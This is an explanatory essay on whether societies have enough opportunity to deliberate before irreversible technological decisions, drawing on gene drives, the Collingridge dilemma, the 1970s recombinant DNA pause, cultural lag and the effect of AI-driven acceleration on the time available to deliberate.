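# Whether Societies Have Enough Time to Deliberate Before Consequential Technological Decisions

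## What the question asks

Societies sometimes make irreversible choices about a technology that shape life for generations. Building the first nuclear weapons was one such choice, and releasing an insect whose altered genes would spread through a whole wild species would be another. Historians, philosophers and lawmakers all have reason to ask whether people had enough time to think before such a choice, or will have enough before the next one. Counting the years is not enough to answer that question.

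Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against a course of action, alone or together, while being willing to change one's mind. A decision about a technology is consequential if it has large, lasting effects on many people, including people who had no part in making it. Most decisions about technology don't meet this definition. For example, a hospital that buys the wrong scheduling software loses some money but can buy a replacement. A society can also make a decision without a vote or a signature, by letting a technology spread without discussing it when it could have done otherwise.

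### Irreversible decisions and lock-in

An irreversible decision is one that people cannot undo, or could undo only with sacrifices no one would accept. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adopts a stricter definition from Verbruggen, under which the effects last a long time, revoking them is impossible or extremely costly, and the change creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. The paper then uses a looser standard, "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Its example is electricity, since a country could in principle abolish its grid, but the attempt would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people.

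The word "irreversible" covers two different worries. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time does not run backwards. One worry is about losing flexibility, or option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open because one expects to learn more. The other is about losing something unique. Either can arise without the other. A country that ties its whole railway to an unusual gauge gives up flexibility but destroys nothing unique, while the extinction of an obscure beetle destroys something unique and may hardly affect later choices.

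Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or technologies have become so fixed that later generations cannot change them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill finds "cannot" slightly wrong, because rulers who keep a society in one shape forever could change their minds but never do, and he regards such cases as central. The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under their definition, lock-in occurs at the moment when some feature of society, whose long-run outcome had been quite uncertain, is left with far fewer possible outcomes. The definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty has to disappear, so lock-in comes in degrees. It can also result from many small steps, each easy to reverse, without any single irreversible decision.

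### Four stages of decision

A society can make decisions about a technology at four stages. It can decide whether to research the technology, whether to build a working device or organism, whether to deploy it while its makers can still withdraw it, and whether to let it spread until no one can withdraw it.

Gene drives are a current example. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, rather than the usual half or so. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that the research consortium Target Malaria has used one to make female malaria mosquitoes sterile, and that whole caged populations collapsed. So people have already decided to research and build gene drives, but not whether to deploy them. According to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*, nobody has yet released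 gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, and Target Malaria hopes to hold field trials in an African country by 2030. Burkina Faso suspended the project on its territory in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty.

The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the US scientific academies, lays out a similar path in five phases: preparation, laboratory research, field research, staged release into the environment, and surveillance afterwards. The path includes decision points and returns to earlier phases when a study finds something new. The report also explains why the later phases are hard to separate. Regulators of genetically modified organisms in the United States and many other countries rely on confinement, but a gene drive is designed to spread. The first release could therefore be irreversible, unless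 researchers find a way to build in a period when it can still be reversed.

Nuclear weapons became irreversible in a different way. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* notes that warfare could not go back to what it had been once the world knew how to make and use them. Dismantling every warhead would not remove that knowledge, so a technology can become irreversible well before it is widespread.

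The question assumes that people make decisions at these stages, rather than building whatever can be built. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, collects cases in which they stopped or held back. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, which limited the weapon's spread. Maas adds that unbuilt technologies leave few traces, so the true number of such cases may be higher. These cases are good evidence that people can stop, but weaker evidence that they stopped because they had thought the matter through, since some of the projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic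 infighting or a belief that they would not work.

### Time, deliberation and opportunity

When someone claims that a society "had decades to think about it," it is easy to confuse three things: the time that passed, the deliberation people did, and the opportunity they had to deliberate. Three invented cases show the difference.

Calendar time is the interval between when a choice first comes into view and when someone makes it. Suppose a ministry receives a plan to divert a river and files it unread. Twelve years later, a new minister finds the plan and signs it the same afternoon. The country had twelve years of calendar time but spent at most an afternoon thinking about the plan.

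Deliberation is the act of weighing a decision, as distinct from the time available for it. Suppose a town has nine days to accept or refuse an underground store for toxic waste. Residents meet every evening, question geologists who disagree with each other, and reverse their first vote. The town has deliberated more in those nine days than the ministry did in twelve years, though it may still have needed more time.

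People have an opportunity to deliberate when they know a choice is coming and have the facts, and the time to weigh them, while the course can still be changed. Suppose an island's council spends five years testing a modified fish and keeps the tests secret until the fish are in the sea. The islanders have no opportunity to deliberate during those five years because they don't know about the tests. They could debate the fish for ten years afterward, but they could no longer decide whether to release it.

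Whether a society had no opportunity to deliberate or failed to use one affects where the fault lies and what might fix it. More years would not have helped the ministry, which wasted the opportunity it had, or the islanders, who never had one.

A society can also have less opportunity to deliberate over the same number of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about very rapid technological change, presents a thought experiment in which the century from 1925 to 2025 has all the same inventions, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The same events would still span a hundred years, but people would do perhaps a tenth as much thinking.

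### Looking back and looking ahead

The same criteria apply whether we ask if society had enough time before a past decision or will have enough before a future one, but the evidence differs. Someone studying a past decision, such as one about nuclear weapons, can use dates, minutes and memoirs, but also knows how events turned out. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event ended overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to people who didn't know. A historian therefore has to reconstruct what people could have known at the time and judge them by that.

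When the question is about a future decision, such as whether to release gene-drive mosquitoes, any answer is a forecast, because nobody knows yet how long the opportunity to deliberate will last or which facts will matter. The answer can still be useful, because people who conclude that they will have too little time may be able to get more or start thinking earlier.

A second problem is that hindsight tempts people to judge a decision by its outcome. If a technology turned out well, they tend to assume that someone thought it through properly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested 20 students for this habit. One case described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The physician has the same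 information in both versions of the case, but the operation succeeds in one and the man dies in the other. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 to 3, and their average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

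People ought to judge the process of deliberation rather than its results. In *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon calls behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". A society that approves a new chemical after an hour's discussion has deliberated badly, even if the chemical proves harmless. If it instead studies the chemical for years, hears the objections and acts on the best evidence, it may have deliberated well, even if the chemical later causes harm that no available test could have revealed.

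Outcomes still provide some evidence about decisions, and Baron and Hershey describe two uses for them. When an observer does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision, which is why governments set up inquiries after accidents. Results also teach people the odds when there are many similar decisions. The second use is of little help here, because there are few decisions like the one to build nuclear weapons. The first does apply, so a disaster is a good reason to open the archives. But successes rarely prompt an inquiry, so careless deliberation that happened to end well tends to go unexamined.

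### Why lasting effects raise the stakes

Most people who bear a decision's effects had some chance to object and can correct the mistake if those effects fade within ten years, but nearly everyone who bears effects lasting centuries was absent when the decision was made. The philosopher Hans Jonas built an ethical argument on this difference in his lecture *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). Earlier ethics, he says, dealt with acts whose effects stayed close in space and time, so a person of good will already knew enough to act well, and nobody blamed him for remote consequences. The effects of modern technology spread across the globe, accumulate and cannot be reversed. Jonas argues that responsibility must therefore extend as far as power does, which makes knowledge of the consequences "a prime duty". He concedes that people cannot fully discharge this duty, because their ability to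 predict lags behind their ability to act. Admitting ignorance is therefore part of the duty, and ignorance of the ultimate effects is itself a reason for restraint. He adds that the unborn have no lobby, so they will have no one to represent them in ordinary politics.

The book proposes what Jonas calls a "heuristics of fear". According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, this means that people should use forecasting to picture vividly what a new technology might do, then let the thought of future generations' misfortunes move them.

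Jonas gives a strong reason to think harder about actions with further-reaching effects, but much less guidance on how much thinking is enough. If foresight always lags behind power, no amount of time closes the gap, and the argument shifts from deliberating first towards holding back, which also harms people. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to a World Health Organization count cited by UA.News, and a gene drive might one day prevent many such deaths.

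Another objection is that the effects of most actions fade over long enough periods, so only extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, just as a roulette ball bounces wildly before settling in one slot. His reply rests largely on technologies that do not exist yet, such as artificial intelligence that would enforce institutions indefinitely, so it applies better to the forward-looking question than to the backward-looking one. Jonas's argument does not require permanence, because any effect that outlasts the people who chose it raises the problem of those who had no say.

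### The criteria

Whether a society's opportunity to deliberate was adequate depends on eight things.

1. There has to be a decision window, a period in which people know enough to judge the technology and can still change its course at bearable cost; the Collingridge dilemma is the worry that the knowledge arrives only when change has become hard.
2. The pace of the technology determines how much thinking fits into that period, since human minds and institutions do not speed up along with it.
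3. Delay has costs, in benefits forgone and dangers left standing, and at some point they outweigh what further deliberation would add.
4. Someone has to settle whose agreement a decision needs, from a handful of experts to society at large.
5. Deliberation can be good or bad, and judging it takes some measure of how well people heard the evidence and answered one another's reasons.
6. The result must be able to alter the decision, or the discussion was only a show.
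7. Institutions and people need the ability to foresee, judge, decide, enforce and correct their own mistakes.
8. Reflection needs some account of when it may end, most of all on moral questions, for which some philosophers propose a "long reflection" that, as the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry records, might take centuries or far longer.

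## When a society can still change course

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) finds that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, much of which concerns ways out of it.

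In 1900, for example, a city could have restricted petrol cars at little cost, but nobody knew what millions of them would do to the air. By the time Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to exhaust fumes in the 1950s, people had built the city around driving. Regulators did eventually clean up exhausts, so the dilemma delayed correction and made it expensive but did not prevent it.

How hard it is to change course varies from case to case. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, many new technologies do harm in ways that scientists already understand. Regulators can judge a new kind of furnace early, for example, because its smoke is familiar. Cases are harder when scientists have yet to discover how a technology does harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until Mario Molina and Sherwood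 Rowland worked out in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer, and by then industry was using them on a large scale. The article concludes that a newly discovered kind of harm predicts delay and conflict better than a new technology does.

### The decision window

Over time, people learn more about a technology's effects, but changing course also becomes harder. The decision window opens when a society knows enough about those effects to make a choice, and closes when changing course becomes too hard.

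Suppose a country is considering a soil microbe that replaces fertiliser. By the start of year 6, people know enough from trials to judge its effects. From the start of year 10, so many farms rely on it that withdrawing it would cause food shortages. The country therefore has four years to decide, but a proper public process, with expert review, hearings and a vote, takes five. If the process begins when the trial results arrive, it ends at the start of year 11, a year too late.

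The country could shorten the process to four years, or cap the area where the microbe is used so that farms do not come to rely on it before year 11. It could also begin the process in year 5, before the results are in, and use that first year to agree on what harm people would refuse to accept and which trials would reveal it. In general, if people know enough in year K, the process takes D years, and E of those years can usefully come before K, a society can decide in time only if K + D − E is no later than the year the window closes.

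Suppose instead that the microbe's effects on the soil take until year 12 to appear, while reversal still becomes impractical in year 10. The country then has no window, because by the time it knows enough to decide, it can no longer reverse course. Deliberating faster would not help, since even an instant vote would come before the effects were known or after reversal had become impractical. The country has to find a way to learn sooner, keep withdrawal practical for longer, or decide without knowing the effects. Refusing the microbe also means deciding without that knowledge. It preserves option value, but farmers forgo whatever the microbe would have done for them.

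In practice, the window for changing course is less clearly defined, because "enough" knowledge and "bearable" cost are both judgements, and a seed company may judge them differently from a neighbouring farmer. Collingridge offered a partial measure of bearable cost, which he called "control cost". Genus and Stirling explain this as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. The measure does not specify who should pay, even though a cost that is trivial for a treasury may ruin a village.

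### What closes a window

Investment is the most familiar reason that changing course becomes difficult. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects may run cheaply once they work, but if they prove to be a mistake, society's response is slow and expensive. Investment also gives companies and their workers a stake in continuing, so they defend the projects.

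Caution can lead a society to depend on a technology. In what Collingridge called the "hedging circle", energy planners expect demand to rise and build extra power stations. Consumers adjust to the larger supply and use more, which seems to confirm the forecast. After a few rounds, saving energy looks reckless, because planners count the cost of a shortage but overlook that of building too much.

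Competition between firms or states also narrows the options, because rivals put their effort into getting ahead on the existing path and stop looking for alternatives. Any rival that pauses alone risks falling behind. Precedent narrows the options through rules, since a regulator that has approved one modified mosquito must explain why it refuses a second that passes the same tests.

These pressures usually build gradually, so a society can see its chance to change course shrinking and respond. But the spread of knowledge can end that chance in a day. Nobody can recall a published method the way investors can write off a factory. Even disarmament could not erase the knowledge of nuclear weapons.

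### When a technology creates the concepts for judging it

People trying to judge a technology may lack data, and sometimes they also lack a concept that develops only through the technology's use. Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for the way technology and moral values alter each other.

*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) reconstructs the well-documented case of the mechanical ventilator. Ventilators kept some comatose patients breathing, with their hearts beating, although their brains showed no activity. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of such patients that "we had no language to describe them". Anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance in 1957, and he answered that defining death was a matter for doctors. One American newspaper reported his statement as giving doctors the right to do everything possible to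 keep such a patient alive, while another reported that they could withdraw artificial means. A symposium in 1966 ended without agreement on whether to redefine death. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed criteria for "brain death". Doctors soon widely accepted them, though critics charged that the committee had been too concerned with the supply of organs for transplant.

Doctors could not decide whether to switch off a patient's ventilator, or whether to take organs, until they had settled whether the patient was dead. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a conceptual gap, where no existing concept fits, from a conceptual overlap, where conflicting concepts both seem to fit. The ventilator case looks like an overlap, because an unresponsive patient with a heartbeat seemed to be both alive and dead. Even with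 perfect engineering data on ventilators, a committee in 1945 would probably not have foreseen this problem.

This can make the decision window open later. Nickel and colleagues studied the home pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death, and in all three cases the recorded moral inquiry began after the technology was introduced, sometimes several years after. Three cases, chosen partly because good sources existed, are weak evidence for a general rule. Nickel and colleagues also note that the mere possibility of a technology, such as a chip for selecting the traits of one's children, can unsettle people before anyone has used it. Some moral inquiry can therefore start before a technology is in use.

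On their account, the pill helped replace the values of chastity and fidelity in public discussion with privacy and reproductive autonomy, so people who judge the pill today do so partly with values it helped to spread. They know more about its effects than people did in 1960, but they aren't neutral judges of whether the earlier generation was right to worry.

### The case for learning by use

If people can learn some things about a technology only by using it, perhaps societies should deliberate less beforehand and correct more afterwards. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers make small changes, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong, because nobody can foresee all the results of a grand plan. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case for small steps in 1959, adding that the people affected should keep pushing back and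 adjusting to one another. Collingridge drew on both men. He regarded error as unavoidable, so he advised societies to choose technologies that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. That means building many small power stations rather than a few vast ones, keeping fixed costs low where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, and keeping several alternatives available, all of which give a society longer to change course.

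Considerable historical evidence supports this view. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have been remarkably successful at limiting environmental and safety risks, even though regulation often lagged behind. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls tightened. Flying has become steadily safer as airlines have tracked nonfatal failures and learned from them.

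Forecasts have done less well. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls early predictions that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, and later ones that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. What happened was more complicated. A society that deliberated on such forecasts for ten years would have spent part of that time on the wrong problem.

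But trial and error works only if a society can try again after a mistake. The UCLA article counts late correction as a success only where nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning it does not suddenly collapse or change permanently before the rules catch up. A gene drive that spreads through a whole wild species on its first release leaves no chance to correct a mistake. Learning by use also fails when harm takes decades to appear, because by then people have repeated the error in many places.

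Collingridge urged societies to avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps, but someone must first work out which decisions those are. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, adds that designing a flexible technology takes foresight about what might go wrong, which people lack early on. She also doubts that flexibility is always enough. A large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects today's communications, and an adjustable design would not remove that ability. Problems such as climate change also seem to call for faster and larger changes than small steps allow.

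So a society that plans to learn by using a technology still has to decide in advance whether a mistake could be corrected. It can reasonably start small and learn if so, but it has to deliberate before the first use if the mistake couldn't be corrected or nobody can tell.

### Two ways to judge early

De Jong proposes asking different ethical questions at different stages of a technology's development. She borrows the Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale that NASA devised to track a technology from basic research to the market. At levels 1 to 3, when a technology is little more than an idea and a proof of concept, she recommends studying what people promise about it, which values lie behind the promises, who has the power to shape the plans and who will have to live with the results. At levels 4 to 6, when prototypes exist, people can begin to assess likely consequences, and from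 level 7 these become the main subject. She puts quantum computing at the bottom of the scale, yet finds that most ethical debate about it already concerns its effects, which she considers speculative. Quantum sensors are much closer to use, so people can usefully debate their effects now.

In the soil microbe example, the country could use this scheme to decide what to discuss in year 5. The scheme's weakness is that its scale measures how close a technology is to the market but not how hard it would be to withdraw. A new battery and a gene drive could both be at level 6, yet a first field trial might make only the gene drive impossible to recall. De Jong accepts that a vast potential impact can justify attention to unlikely scenarios and that factors other than maturity may matter, and for irreversible technologies these exceptions would determine what to discuss more than maturity does.

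Lazar defends anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems in advance and use that knowledge to shape it. He would confine it to what he calls the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. Within that range, he asks what dangers and opportunities would follow if a plausible extension of today's systems gained a certain ability and society were otherwise much as it is now. His example is AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. In an economy dominated by large platform companies, such agents would tend to concentrate power further. Designers and lawmakers could counteract this tendency, and he does not present it as a prediction.

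He thinks this work is most worthwhile when progress is fast, the gap between discovery and widespread use could be short, outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some way to influence them. A short gap leaves little time to learn from use, and if people can still influence the outcomes, there is still time to change course. As evidence that the method works, he points to researchers who showed early on that careless machine learning would discriminate against minorities. He credits their warnings with keeping the actual harm below what many feared. That is plausible, but the harm would also have fallen short of those fears if the warnings had been exaggerated, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

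Neither proposal would have identified the ozone problem in advance. When chlorofluorocarbons came into use around 1930, nobody knew the chemistry that made them dangerous, so even careful people could not have foreseen the harm. When the relevant knowledge already exists but no one has yet put it together, early judgement can give a society more time to decide.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1977

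In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. They could then insert it into bacteria using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg described work on combining DNA from a bacterial virus with DNA from a monkey tumour virus. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people there argued until midnight over the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. One fear was that common gut bacteria might carry dangerous genes into the human population.

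Berg put off his riskiest experiments. In 1973, scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. The time left to change course was already shrinking, because other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the requests came from scientists planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier.

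Berg's committee met at MIT in April 1974 and, in an open letter published on 26 July, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the committee also urged caution about joining animal DNA to plasmids and called for an international meeting to discuss the risks. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the pause.

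About 150 scientists and a few others, including lawyers, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They replaced most of the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its June 1976 guidelines on these principles, setting four levels of laboratory containment and prohibiting some experiments. The guidelines were binding on researchers who took NIH money, but not on private companies.

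In the summer of 1976, Harvard was planning a higher-containment laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After heated public hearings, the city council asked for a halt to such work in the city and appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a group of local residents who did not work in the field. The board heard scientists on both sides and in January 1977 recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra local safeguards. The council wrote those conditions into law the following month. The NIH relaxed its own rules in late 1978 and again in the early 1980s, as researchers had found no sign of the feared hazards. It eventually exempted most routine experiments.

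The scientists knew very little about the risks when they called the pause, but the research was unusually easy to control because few laboratories could do it, the researchers knew one another, and public agencies paid for most of it. The pause lasted about seven months, a modest delay that preserved the chance to change course. Starting with strict rules was also sound by Collingridge's standard, because the scientists could relax them later if they proved too cautious. If they had started with lax rules and a dangerous organism had escaped, tighter rules might have come too late.

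None of this proves that the scientists judged the danger correctly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open the possibility that nobody knew enough for the risk assessment to mean much, in which case they gambled and were lucky. The absence of a disaster cannot show that their judgment was sound, because a poorly judged decision can also turn out well.

Critics also object that Asilomar narrowed the question to laboratory safety. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing "appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards of this work". According to *A Controversy On Tape*, people at the time were asking not only about the danger to public health but also whether moving genes between species was ethical and whether the new methods would lead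 to the genetic engineering of human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* cites a medical magazine that had already described human genetic engineering in May 1973 as a subject "widely discussed by layman and scientists alike".

The organisers had reason to focus on safety, which was the urgent question. Bacteria might have escaped from a laboratory in 1975, whereas nobody could yet engineer a human being, so there was still plenty of time to decide whether anyone should. The narrow agenda also made agreement possible within a few days. But it left the broader questions without a forum while laboratories and, soon afterwards, companies were investing in the technique. The Cambridge board did not provide one, because the council had asked it about risks to public health.

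## How faster technology leaves less time to deliberate

A society may do only a little useful thinking in a ten-year decision window, because laws, habits and minds change at their own speed. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in machines and factories and the change in the laws and customs that people need to live with them. This delay sometimes lasts decades.

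Ogburn's most detailed case is industrial accidents in the United States. Accidents were few on farms and in small workshops, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been careless. Factories and railways made injuries common, but from about 1840 the courts held that an employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, or if a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury. Ogburn thought that workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers almost automatically, suited factories much better, and that the country needed it by some point between 1850 and 1870. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but most industrial states had one by the end of 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century. Applying accident rates from the 1910s to earlier employment figures, he estimated that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870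 and 1910. He believed that earlier laws would have prevented many accidents, because employers who pay for injuries try harder to avoid them.

Americans had plenty of time to consider workers' compensation, since Germany had a working scheme by 1884 that American legislators could have studied for a quarter of a century before they acted. Ogburn's explanations for the delay have little to do with a shortage of time. He points to state legislatures, most of which met only every two years, and to the fact that the workers who needed the change were one class in a society that had to agree to it as a whole. A long lag therefore doesn't show that people had too little opportunity to deliberate.

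Measuring a lag also requires judging when the adjustment was due, and a factory owner in 1870 would not have agreed that compensation was overdue. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics called the concept subjective, and adds that the concept let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Briggle and Mitcham similarly argue in *Cultural Lag* that "catching up" involves a series of decisions about what a good life and a good society are. Ogburn partly conceded this when he asked who could call any adjustment ideal.

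Even so, the idea helps explain why speed matters. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* says that when technology changes rapidly and continually, new lags appear as old ones end. Suppose a disruptive technology arrives every 25 years and people take 50 years to adjust to each, so that they are always adjusting to two. If such technologies arrive ten times as often and each adjustment takes just as long, people are adjusting to twenty at once, with the same number of legislators, judges and evenings for public meetings.

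### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology developing faster than the law. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert collected work on it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). In his own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argues that the gap is widening because technologies develop faster and faster, while legislatures are often gridlocked, regulation has become rigid and courts move very slowly. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules.

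Marchant gives an example of a legislature building obsolescence into a law. The US Congress tied the requirements for cleaning up polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard changing, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Congress could have foreseen that the two provisions would clash as scientists learned more about ozone.

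Fixed procedures slow institutions down even in emergencies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. US regulators held a key meeting on emergency approval almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

Marchant's remedies include expedited rule-making, specialised courts, and "sunset clauses", which make a law expire on a set date so that legislators must review it. Some of these gain speed by leaving out deliberation. In direct final rulemaking, a US agency announces a rule and adopts it shortly afterwards without the usual round of public comment. A single objection forces the agency to withdraw the rule, so the method works only for undisputed changes, and consequential decisions about technology are rarely undisputed. Sunset clauses do give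 legislators a chance to deliberate again, but Marchant and colleagues report that legislators often renew expiring rules without careful reconsideration.

In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland considers whether the law could wait until a technology is close to use. He prefers that lawyers follow it from early on, partly because they need time to learn how it works and its design may be locked in by the time they understand it. In terms of the decision window, he wants them to do part of the work before the evidence is complete. This is probably the safest way to gain time because it doesn't shorten anyone's discussion, though some of the effort will go to technologies that never come into use.

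### A century in a decade

Ogburn and Marchant wrote about technology advancing at familiar speeds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks what would happen if technology advanced ten times faster. It imagines all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925.

In this compressed history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Manhattan Project, the programme to build the bomb, starts in October 1926, and the United States drops the bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year.

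In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If events had moved about ten times faster, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

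MacAskill and Moorhouse support the example by quoting Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, who wrote that if the White House had had to decide in twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Kennedy is not a neutral witness. According to American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007), the heroic view of his part in the crisis comes from his own posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*. The historian who was the first outsider to hear the tapes of the president's advisers recalls in a History News Network article that he trusted the memoir until he heard the recording of their first meeting.

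Other evidence does suggest that the advisers seriously considered a riskier course. The Belfer Center's *Fifty Years After Cuban Missile Crisis* describes a draft speech in Robert Kennedy's papers in which the president announces that the air force has already attacked the missile sites. The draft shows that the president's staff had prepared for an attack, and extra days gave him the chance to settle on something else. We can't tell from the draft what he would have chosen with only a day to decide.

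### Why uneven acceleration does harm

The compressed century would be harmless if everything sped up together. Kennedy's advisers would have 31 hours, but they would also think, talk and send messages ten times faster, so they could discuss the crisis as much as they did in 1962. MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that whether such a uniform speed-up would mean anything is a philosophical question.

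Faster technology leaves less time to deliberate because people do not speed up with it. The effect is the same as if technology kept its old pace and people slowed down, as in the paper's other version of the century, where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

It may also take just as long to gather evidence about harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics, computer science and other work that researchers can do by reasoning or simulation. They expect much less acceleration in fields that depend on slow experiments. In the interview, MacAskill gives the example that an ideal trial of how early eating habits affect lifespan would take 70 years, however clever the researchers were.

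The soil microbe discussed earlier shows how faster adoption shortens the time available for a decision. Farms came to depend on the microbe after nine years, the trials took five years, and a proper public process took another five. If farms adopted the microbe ten times faster, they would depend on it after about eleven months. The soil would react no faster, so the trial results would arrive about four years too late, and no public hearing would have been held by then.

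Uneven acceleration can also help, if learning about a technology's effects speeds up more than adopting it. If a simulation revealed the microbe's effects within a month while farmers still took nine years to adopt it, the country would have nearly nine years to decide. Deliberation is possible when people can learn about a technology's effects and act on them faster than they come to depend on it. The worry about AI is that it may make designing and copying new things much faster, but observing their effects on bodies, ecosystems and societies only slightly faster.

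### How much faster people could deliberate

AI could also speed up parts of deliberation. Suppose a public decision takes 50 weeks. Experts spend 40 of them collecting evidence, modelling outcomes and drafting options, which AI can do faster. The other 10 go on hearings, negotiation and people making up their minds, which AI cannot shorten. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for a real decision.

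A decision might take 50 weeks, 40 of them for expert work. If AI makes the expert work ten times faster, that work takes four weeks and the whole decision takes 14, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the expert work took no time, the decision would still take ten weeks, so it could never be more than five times as fast. If technology advanced ten times faster, there would be only five weeks to make the decision.

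In general, if a share *p* of the time can run *s* times faster, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. In the example, *p* is 0.8, so the overall speedup approaches 5 as *s* grows but never reaches it. To keep up with a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to speed up more than nine-tenths of the process. If it made 95 percent of the process 19 times faster, the decision would take five weeks.

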